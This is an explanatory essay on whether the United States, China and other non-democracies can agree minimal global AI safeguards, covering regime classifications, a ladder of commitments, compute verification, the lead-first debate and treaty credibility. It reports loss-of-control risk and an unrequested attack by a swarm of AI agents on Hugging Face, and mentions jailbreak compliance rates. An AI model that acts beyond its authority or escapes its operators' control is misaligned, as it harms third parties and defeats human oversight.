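# Whether minimal global AI safeguards can be agreed with states that are not liberal democracies

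## The states, the limits and the steps an agreement needs

Minimal global AI safeguards are a short list of limits and duties covering dangerous AI that states could accept without sharing political values. Discussion centres on the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems. But harm from AI can cross any border, and most governments, including China's, are not liberal democracies. The question is whether states with competitive elections, independent courts and secure civil liberties can make reliable agreements on AI with states that lack some or all of these.

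Chatham House, a London think tank, calls binding coordination "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions" and suspects that a durable system will come only after a crisis. Others think that even rivals could reach an agreement if it were narrow enough.

The dangers come mostly from frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such a model might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. There might also be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot stop or correct it. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" (SI) for AI of every kind, and the White House says that Xi Jinping agreed to the phrase, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers usually reserve the word for a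 machine far beyond human ability.

### How political scientists sort governments

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, produces a widely used classification of states. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts score states on some 600 attributes, and researchers use the scores to sort states into four classes. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the count for the end of 2025.

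| Class | What sets it apart | States | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and a legislature that constrain the executive; civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, but weaker constraints on the executive or weaker civil liberties | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Israel |
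| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom of expression and association, or unfair voting | 57 | 46% | Russia, India, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar |

"Authoritarian state" covers both kinds of autocracy, from one-party rule to monarchy: 92 states with 74% of the world's people.

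Nord and colleagues classify the United States as an electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over 50 years that it has not counted as a liberal democracy. They moved it chiefly because Congress and the courts constrain the president less than they did, while its elections still score about as well as before. By this classification, an agreement between the United States and China would be between an electoral democracy and a closed autocracy, with no liberal democracy involved. This classification is uncertain, however. The United States, Britain, Canada and Israel all score so close to the threshold for liberal democracy that measurement error could explain why they fall below it, and V-Dem's steering committee endorses the underlying indices but not the sorting of countries into four classes. Measurement error also affects the line between democracy and autocracy. The best estimate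 is 87 democracies, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Countries also move between regime classes faster than treaties change. There were 45 liberal democracies in 2009, so a pact open only to them would have lost almost a third of its members by 2025, even if none had chosen to leave.

Of the 179 countries and territories in the table, 148 are not liberal democracies, and they have little else in common. Russia is in the same class as Singapore, EU member Hungary, and Ukraine, which Russia invaded. China has a ruling party with a large bureaucracy and its own AI industry, whereas Saudi Arabia has a royal family and buys most of its advanced technology abroad. The classification covers how a government holds power at home, but not what it can do with AI or its record on treaties, both of which a negotiator needs to know.

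### Which states matter, and for what

China matters most, because no other authoritarian state has companies that train models near the frontier. Chatham House puts Chinese investment in AI at a projected $98 billion for 2025, against $110 billion of private investment in the United States, though the figures are not directly comparable. Together, the two countries outspend the rest of the world on AI.

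Chinese chips matter nearly as much as Chinese models. Washington licenses the sale of some advanced chips to China and forbids others, which lets it limit how much AI training Chinese companies can do. It will be less able to do this as China makes more of its own chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, and thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's export controls at the time, so his estimate deserves some caution. If China does catch up, limiting Chinese training will depend almost entirely on Beijing's consent.

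Chinese companies also release many open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download, alter and run the model, and the company cannot recall it. An agreement that covered only models run on a company's own machines would miss these downloaded copies. Beijing has diplomatic reasons to let these releases continue. In 2026 Xi offered developing countries help with open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

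The Gulf monarchies matter to an agreement because they can host data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large ones. A limit on training has little effect if companies can do the same training in a country outside the agreement. It is uncertain how much the Gulf states will host, because Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

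None of the leading AI developers is Russian, and Russia's own AI development would not have made an agreement necessary. But Russia could obstruct one, because it has a large nuclear arsenal, a veto in the United Nations Security Council, and armed forces with strong reasons to put AI into weapons. So far it has not taken part in the talks on AI. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, and the AI guardrails that Trump announced afterwards were for "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi.

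Smaller states matter to an agreement because forbidden work could move to them. Chinese customers already use overseas data centres to rent computing power that they could not buy as chips, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on these centres. This shows that companies will go abroad to get round a restriction on hardware, but not whether a laboratory would move its most valuable work to escape a safety rule. Most of these governments have other concerns. According to Chatham House, developing countries want access to chips, data and infrastructure, and middle powers are less interested in strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, surveys existing initiatives in *Global Governance of AI* and expects many of these governments to make their participation conditional on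 a share of the benefits.

Private companies hold most of what an AI treaty would cover, but they would not be parties to it. Chatham House notes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most important decisions on AI, and regulators rely mostly on what those firms choose to report. The United States could therefore agree to a limit and still need a domestic law, or a condition in a licence or contract, before any American laboratory had to observe it.

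### What "minimal" leaves out

A full regulatory code covers everything a society thinks AI might damage, from fair hiring to privacy and police conduct. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. It took years to negotiate, even though the governments involved already shared courts and a market, and Chatham House finds that it has drawn little lasting support outside Europe. To sign such a code, a state must accept a particular view of what it owes its citizens. China's government would not accept the European view, and the American government has its own objections.

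In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) calls the starting point for a minimal agreement "level zero". Bayer, a legal scholar at the Budapest Business School, argues that policies on risks to jobs and freedoms must differ with a country's ideology, while an autonomous AI out of human control would threaten every state. Her proposed treaty organisation would therefore make no reference to human rights or constitutional values. It would have a system for signalling and overseeing the development of human-level AI, basic safety requirements, and a procedure for responding when an AI system misbehaves. Further protocols could follow once states had learned to work together.

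Bayer concedes that even this much carries a value judgement, since it ranks human survival above quick profit. Few governments would dispute that ranking in public. Her evidence that organisations cooperate better when they avoid talk of values is weaker. Her main example is the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, and she notes that most such bodies do not represent governments. Engineers who agree on a standard for wireless networks give up much less than a state that agrees to hold back a weapon. She also counts on the danger seeming remote, which makes compromise feel like a small sacrifice. As advanced AI gets closer, each government will think it has more to lose by restraint, but it will also have more reason to fear the other side's recklessness.

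The drawback of a minimal agreement is that it would leave a government free to use AI to watch and censor its own people, as long as it kept to the listed limits.

### A ladder of ambition

Even short lists of safeguards differ in how much they require of states. A hotline requires the least, since officials on each side only have to keep a line open and answer it. If a power grid failed and one government suspected the other's AI, a call might prevent a reprisal for an accident. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, which means it lowers the risk of misreading without limiting capability. Regular meetings have the same purpose. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes one example, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries.

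The next step is incident notification, in which each government promises to tell the others, within a fixed time, when an AI system on its territory has done something dangerous, such as breaking into foreign computers. This is harder for a government than answering a telephone, because the news may embarrass it or expose a weakness in its defences.

The next step up is to agree on shared red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that the parties agree must never occur. Leading American and Chinese scientists have already agreed on several. According to the Future of Life Institute, these rule out AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. The scientists agreed on them in Track 2 dialogue, talks between experts of rival states who do not speak for their governments, so the list binds nobody.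 Governments can adopt a red line in a treaty, which binds the states that join it under international law. They can also use a political declaration, a public statement of intent without legal force, which is quicker to make than a treaty but easier to abandon.

Verified limits on training are a much longer step up. Verification is the means by which one party gains evidence that another is keeping an agreement, and it works best on things that inspectors can count. Compute, the computing work used to train or run AI, is the leading candidate. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one sum or multiplication on a pair of numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

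training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where tokens are the fragments of text in the training material. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parties might forbid training runs above some such figure, or require notice and safety tests before one began.

A state can check a limit of this kind with its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence and need no help from the other side. The parties can also let inspectors in, as most states do under the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which accounts for and inspects nuclear material. Inspection raises the transparency–security trade-off, because access open enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept outside access to confidential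 weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind an industry it could regulate at home. If that is right, the hardest step on the ladder is the one up to this rung.

A ban on certain systems is the most demanding limit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", in the researchers' sense of the word. An international ban would require the leading states to give up what many of their officials regard as a decisive strategic advantage. It would also have to apply everywhere, since a single state outside it might gain that advantage alone.

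An agreement's height on the ladder is separate from its legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty that bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A modest limit that each side can check may constrain a government more than a sweeping one that nobody can check.

### The order of the work

Before any talks, a government has to decide whether to negotiate with an authoritarian rival, considering what it might lose by waiting or by making the rival look respectable. It then has to judge whether the rival will keep its word. If the rival might do so under the right conditions, negotiators look for interests that both sides share, use them to choose limits, and write those limits so that someone can check them. The United States and China have to settle the core of the agreement, because little would remain of it without either of them. Other states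 join afterwards, or at least in a different role.

To check compliance, inspectors can find out where the chips and data centres are, but they need other methods to learn what the chips are doing and what the resulting models can do. The last step is to make compliance worthwhile, so that the agreement survives a change of leader or a major advance in the technology. Real negotiations return to earlier steps, for example when a limit turns out to be impossible to check and the drafters have to choose another.

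By early December 2026 the United States and China had taken only the first step, a September agreement to set up an AI safety channel and hold a dialogue. Bessent said that the two presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no written statement of this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump had told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a day later he promised "joint guardrails" without giving details or a date.

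## Deciding whether to negotiate with authoritarian governments at all

The September dialogue began while Americans were still arguing about whether to bargain with Beijing on AI. Trump thought the priority was to stay ahead, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Among people who have explained their positions at length, some want democracies to build a commanding lead before negotiating. Others would sign a narrow agreement now, covering only dangers that threaten every government. Still others think that the race is the main danger and that its supporters exaggerate the authoritarian threat.

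### Building a lead first

The fullest case for leading first comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, compares a future in which democracies are far ahead with one in which China has almost caught up. Its argument has four premises:

1. Whoever builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use.
2. An authoritarian government in that position would use it for repression at home and military advantage abroad.
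3. The United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models.
4. A large lead gives American companies time to be careful, and gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation.

The second premise has the most evidence. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to control ethnic minorities. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest everyone else, and capable AI might remove that need. But an American lead in AI would only delay this. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches America's 2028 capabilities in 2029 or 2030. The delay is worth having only if democracies use it well, for example to secure their computer networks.

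Anthropic itself qualifies the first premise. It accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad, so the country with the best model would not necessarily set the rules.

The fourth premise combines a claim about safety with a claim about bargaining. On safety, Anthropic argues that in a close race companies would release models without testing them properly, and governments would be afraid to regulate. This is plausible, but American companies also race each other, and would keep doing so if China were far behind. Trump already believes the United States is ahead and treats this as a reason not to slow down.

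States that were behind in nuclear weapons have both refused and accepted unequal agreements. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, but meant to keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. But most states without nuclear weapons accepted the unequal terms of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. China is more like the Soviet Union of 1946 than like those states, because it has a serious AI programme of its own and expects to catch up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign anything that keeps it permanently in second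 place, though he still wants Washington to use economic pressure to get a deal.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the strategy to other countries in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Less naturally aligned states could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. China's government could not meet that standard without giving up much of how it rules, so the proposal gives it little reason to negotiate.

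### Whether Amodei changed his mind about China

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

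The last of these is a change from June. Amodei now treats authoritarian governments as possible parties to an agreement while they are still authoritarian, and he stresses that their compliance must be verifiable. He also says the steps need not come strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could begin before the democracies finish their own arrangements. The change from May is smaller, because the May paper already supported engaging China on safety "to the extent this is possible", a qualification he repeats in September.

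Amodei still wants democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian regimes. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his key condition that any slowdown in democracies is "limited by the lead" they have. If they slow down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thinks a global agreement on the pace of development is "unlikely". Shultz also describes a CBS interview in which Amodei thought the United States and China could probably sign only one treaty, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

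In November, Amodei (2026) restated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident hotline that the White House had arranged with Beijing. At the end of the year he therefore favored negotiating while keeping the lead, whereas in May he had expected the lead to make negotiation productive.

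### How large the lead is

If a slowdown can last only as long as the lead, the size of the lead determines how much safety work there is time for. In May, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave a more exact figure in January 2026. Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single capability score, and measures how long a Chinese model took to match each score that an American model had reached first. The method covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies in either country may keep stronger ones to themselves. Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it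 equally good at real work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The estimate came from outside data and covered models wherever their developers were. This gap overlaps with the one Epoch measured because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The institute's figure is more useful for judging when anyone who can download a model will have access to a dangerous capability, while Epoch's is more useful for judging the contest between the two countries.

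Neither figure shows how much a month is worth. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If both countries improve at the same rate, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

A seven-month lag then makes the leader twice as capable in software and about 2.6 times as capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months would make the leader 5 to 28 times as capable in cybersecurity. These ratios describe performance on tests, and a country with twice the score does not have twice the military power. But they explain why a lag that sounds short can worry a government, and why the same lag matters more as progress gets faster.

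Hardware estimates show a much wider gap. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, without giving a source. The first estimate covers what two companies make in a year, while the second covers everything installed, which in China includes many American chips. Neither includes the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite this shortage. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, but also to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

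These numbers are a problem for the September plan. Amodei hopes that a slowdown will give safety research "an extra year or two". American companies lead by only about seven months, so they could not slow down for that long on their own without falling behind. They would have to lengthen their lead first, or persuade China to slow down as well. The plan therefore depends on cooperation with Beijing more than Amodei's tone suggests.

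Distillation may reduce the difficulty. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models as heavily as Anthropic says, slower progress in the United States would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. The United States could then slow by more than its present lead before China overtook it. Nobody knows how much more, because nobody has seen how Chinese laboratories would do without a stronger model to learn from.

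### A narrow agreement with any government

Like Bayer, supporters of a narrow agreement start from dangers that threaten every state. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill wrote with the help of an AI model, sets three conditions for putting a risk on the agenda: both countries must be vulnerable to it, neither must be able to protect itself alone, and both must want to prevent it even while they compete. He thinks cooperating on such risks would require little trust. He proposes that senior officials meet every quarter in a neutral country, without addressing the wider contest over technology.

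Screening DNA orders is a good example. Some companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them, so a terrorist who had used AI to design a pathogen might still need a supplier. These companies can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and look into the customer. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that 34% of the world's suppliers are in China and points out that one careless supplier can defeat the precautions of all the rest. An American screening rule alone would therefore leave Americans exposed. A rule in both countries would protect both, be fairly easy to check, and cost AI developers almost nothing.

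The July attack on Hugging Face also supports this argument. The agents that carried it out belonged to a company in San Francisco, and American elections and courts did not prevent it. China would have had as much reason to worry about a worse attack as the United States has to worry about an accident in Beijing.

The easiest agreements cover only part of the danger. Neither government loses anything it values by screening DNA orders. Agreeing on how to prevent loss of control is harder, because each country thinks it will get ahead by building more capable and independent systems, which is also the work most likely to cause loss of control. Both want to avoid disaster, but each is still tempted to take a small extra risk for a large advantage. Easy agreements may lead to harder ones, as some advocates expect, but two years after the United States and China affirmed human control over the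 use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, they had still not agreed on any limit for frontier models.

Even so, this argument is the hardest to reject outright, because it requires so little. A government that distrusts China completely can still want Chinese companies to check orders for smallpox DNA. The argument is also compatible with trying to stay ahead of China in AI. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead, partly for leverage, while researching verification and preparing for diplomacy. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, likewise rejects both complete containment and complete cooperation.

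### The race as the danger

Other critics think the lead-first strategy could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) first questions what "lead" means, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better drones or more factories that use AI. A lead in AI matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and a country with the best model still has to build the drones. He thinks Amodei asserts, without demonstrating, that a better model would bring military domination.

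He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape its makers' control, but when he turns to China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If control is in doubt, the winner of the race might not control its own systems. Amodei could reasonably answer that both dangers are possible and that he has to guard against each. But he then has to compare them, and a lead is worth less the more likely a loss of control is.

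Bauschard's most serious point is that China might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it thought an American advantage was about to become permanent. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which gave this warning. If so, a 24-month lead might increase the risk of war, although Anthropic expects it to deter aggression. There is no direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, but the danger is familiar when one power expects another to become much stronger. It counts most against the plan to build an overwhelming lead first and negotiate later, since Beijing would feel most threatened before talks began.

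The claim that the authoritarian threat is overstated is weaker. Shultz says Amodei implies without evidence that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. Anthropic had given some evidence about what Chinese companies do, while acknowledging that more researchers there are worried. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show weaker protection against misuse, but they are little evidence of whether Chinese models are more likely to escape control. Shultz also concedes that China uses AI for censorship and predictive policing. He argues more convincingly that American companies have not been careful either.

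Critics also question the motives behind the strategy. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. Anthropic's self-interest does not make its argument false, but it is a good reason to check the company's estimates against those of people with less to gain.

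Hostile language may itself make cooperation harder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter from a policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The letter acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders. Beijing still agreed to a dialogue with Washington later in the month that Amodei's essay appeared.

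Few critics of the AI race want the United States to stop by itself. Bauschard accepts that it cannot halt while China continues. The alternative to racing is then an agreement that both countries keep, so these critics need a reliable way to check compliance at least as much as Amodei does.

### Objections of principle

One objection that would apply even if an agreement worked as intended is that it would legitimise repression. A government that jails its critics gains prestige when it sits beside democracies as a responsible guardian of humanity, and its partners may keep quiet about the prisoners to protect the talks. Democracies faced the same problem in the Cold War, and cooperation did not always require silence. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western governments accepted Europe's post-war borders, as Moscow wanted, and obtained Soviet commitments on human rights. Soviet dissidents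 then set up groups to report violations. The authorities imprisoned many of them, but the dissidents could appeal to commitments their government had made. An AI agreement that did not mention rights, such as Bayer's "level zero", would give dissidents no such commitments to appeal to.

A second objection is that governments mean different things by "safety". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". In 2009 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members included China and Russia, adopted an information security agreement that listed among its threats the spread of information harmful to a country's political system. If a treaty required "safe" models without defining the word, a government could cite the treaty to justify censorship at home and to demand that foreign companies cooperate.

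Monitoring could also entrench whoever does it. An agency that knows where every large computer is and what it is doing has power over companies and perhaps over political opponents. Limits on training could protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. Amodei himself worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of advanced AI.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

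The recent United Nations treaty on cybercrime gives some idea of how serious these objections are. Russia had long disliked the Budapest Convention of 2001, a European-led treaty on cybercrime, in part because it lets investigators obtain some data from another country without asking that country's government. In 2019 Russia proposed that the United Nations write a new treaty. China supported the proposal, while the United States and the European Union opposed it. The General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions.

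Democracies then joined the negotiations. Staying away would not have blocked a treaty, since the negotiating committee could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. Russia's draft had included crimes such as extremism and incitement to subversive activities, which governments often use against their opponents. The final text leaves these out. It requires states to outlaw eleven kinds of conduct, including hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children.

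Rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, still opposed it. Their main concern was that the duty to help other states collect electronic evidence extends far beyond those eleven crimes, to any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Each country sets its own sentences, so where criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship carries such a sentence, the police can ask for foreign help in gathering evidence of it. The groups also feared secret surveillance and the prosecution of researchers who look for security flaws in good faith.

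Negotiators added several protections to the treaty. One article says that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. Iran called a vote to delete this article and lost by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. Another article requires safeguards on surveillance, though it leaves much of their content to national law. A state may also refuse a request for help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin. But this right protects people only if the state receiving the request chooses to use it. Two repressive governments can help each other pursue an exile, and the treaty has no independent body to stop them.

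The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. About 70 governments, including China, Russia, Britain and France, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the European Union. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. Rights groups also objected to the location, because Vietnam jails people for what they write online.

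The case supports both sides. Democracies removed the worst crimes from the draft and won protections by large majorities, which they could not have done without taking part in the negotiations. But they also agreed to a system of mutual help with surveillance that they had voted against. Its most dangerous provision remained because the drafters defined its scope by the length of the prison sentence a crime carries.

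### Confining a deal to catastrophic harms

An AI agreement could avoid that mistake with a closed list of harms, defined by physical effects or by what a system can do. The list would include helping someone make a pathogen but not producing "harmful information". Amodei suggests a similar approach for American law, in which the government could block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with protections against political favouritism. The agreement could also state that it creates no duty to remove, filter or report what people say. The wording on cyberattacks would need particular care because of how Russia and China view information security.

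What an agreement monitors also matters. The cybercrime convention helps governments investigate people, but an AI agreement could confine inspectors to chips, data centres and the tests that companies run on their models, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Some danger would remain. If inspectors asked who rents a large data centre and why, they would be collecting information about customers, some of whom may be dissidents or journalists. Setting a high threshold of computing power for such checks would help, since very few private individuals rent enough to train a frontier model.

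These limits answer the censorship objection fairly well but do less to prevent entrenchment. A closed list restricts what inspectors may do, but a limit on training still favours whoever was ahead when it took effect. Fist and colleagues would reject any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious laboratories or countries, or that creates a regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies. An agreement could also expire after a fixed term unless its members renewed it, which would give those outside the leading group a regular chance to object.

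An authoritarian government can gain prestige by signing even a narrow agreement. Democracies can reduce this effect by continuing to criticise repression, even if silence would win cooperation, but they cannot remove it. Whether the agreement is worth this drawback depends on how much it protects them, and it would give them no protection from a government that secretly broke it.

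## Judging whether an authoritarian government will keep its word

A government that signs an AI agreement can later break it in secret or leave it openly. Many people expect authoritarian governments to be more likely to do either, since their leaders face no free elections and control much of what outsiders can see. Political scientists have tested this expectation since the 1990s and found it much more accurate for some kinds of autocracy than for others.

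### Why a democracy's promise might be worth more

The main argument is about audience costs, the punishment that leaders suffer at home for backing down from a public commitment. James Fearon, an American political scientist, set out the idea in 1994 to explain military threats. A president who threatens war and then does nothing looks weak or incompetent, and voters may remove him. Foreign governments know this, so they take his threat more seriously. The same reasoning applies to promises. If a president signed a limit on AI training and then ignored it, his opponents could use that against him at the next election.

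Courts and legislatures may also hold a leader to an agreement. Once Congress writes a promise into law, the president cannot drop it by executive order, and people can sue if he tries. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, which compares Japan and the United States, argues that such constraints can make leaders keep an agreement even when nothing abroad compels them to. Domestic politics also affects how well other countries can monitor compliance. An American laboratory that carried out a forbidden training run would have to hide it from reporters, congressional committees and its own staff.

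McGillivray and Smith (2000) add that states often punish a foreign leader rather than the whole country. They stop cooperating with a leader who cheats and resume when someone else takes office. A leader whom voters can easily replace may lose office for cheating, and so has a reason not to cheat.

These arguments have weak points. Breaking a promise hurts a leader only if the people who can punish him want it kept. Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal in 2016, so leaving it pleased his supporters. Elections also bring in successors who never made the promise. China's negotiators know that a new American president will take office in January 2029 and could abandon whatever Trump has agreed.

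Voters may also know too little to punish their leaders. Slantchev argues that citizens who hear only from the government and the opposition cannot make credible threats against their leaders, because politicians choose what to tell them. A free press may give democracies some advantage, but he thinks it is misleading to treat regime type as a measure of audience costs.

### How autocracies differ

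Many autocrats also have an audience that can remove them. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their own posts. Jessica Weeks, another American political scientist, argued in 2008 that an autocrat faces audience costs under three conditions. Senior officials must be able to act together without the leader catching them first, they must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk. These conditions often hold under collective leaderships, but not under a personalist ruler, who controls the security services and senior appointments himself.

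Weeks tested this on about 1,600 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. In each dispute one state threatened or used force, and she recorded whether its target responded with military action. If targets responded less often to a certain kind of government, they probably believed that such governments were serious. Her statistical model allowed for differences in power, distance, alliances and the subject of the dispute.

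| Government that began the dispute | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy, one-party state or monarchy run by a ruling family | About 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Personalist regimes met resistance about 1.8 times as often as stable democracies, while one-party states met it about as often as democracies did. The estimates are imprecise, and the figure for military regimes could easily be due to chance.

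This is indirect evidence about treaties, because a state that makes believable threats does not necessarily keep its promises. Even for threats, the method has problems. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out that democracies seldom have territorial disputes, the kind most likely to lead to war, so they can choose more carefully which crises to enter. This makes their threats look more effective than they are. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* notes that researchers have measured audience costs only by using regime type as a stand-in, so a test of whether regime type affects them is partly circular.

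Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, studied dealings between pairs of states during the Cold War. She found that two democracies, or two autocracies, cooperated more than a democracy and an autocracy did. She argues that democratic leaders can make credible commitments but suffer badly at home if a partner lets them down, so they are wary of partners who find it harder to commit. An agreement between the United States and China would face this difficulty.

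Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared types of autocracy in a 2014 study of computer-coded news reports from 1990 to 2004. One-party states cooperated more than personalist ones, which fits Weeks's finding. Mattes and Rodríguez also give a similar explanation, arguing that officials in a one-party state can hold the leader to account, that policy changes less abruptly, and that outsiders can see more of how the government makes decisions.

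Military alliances provide a more direct test, because a war shows whether an ally keeps its promise. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely to break their commitments in wars between 1816 and 1944. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch concluded the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), arguing that democratic majorities shift, so voters may not want to fight for a promise that an earlier majority made. The disagreement suggests that any democratic advantage is small or depends heavily on how researchers choose and count cases.

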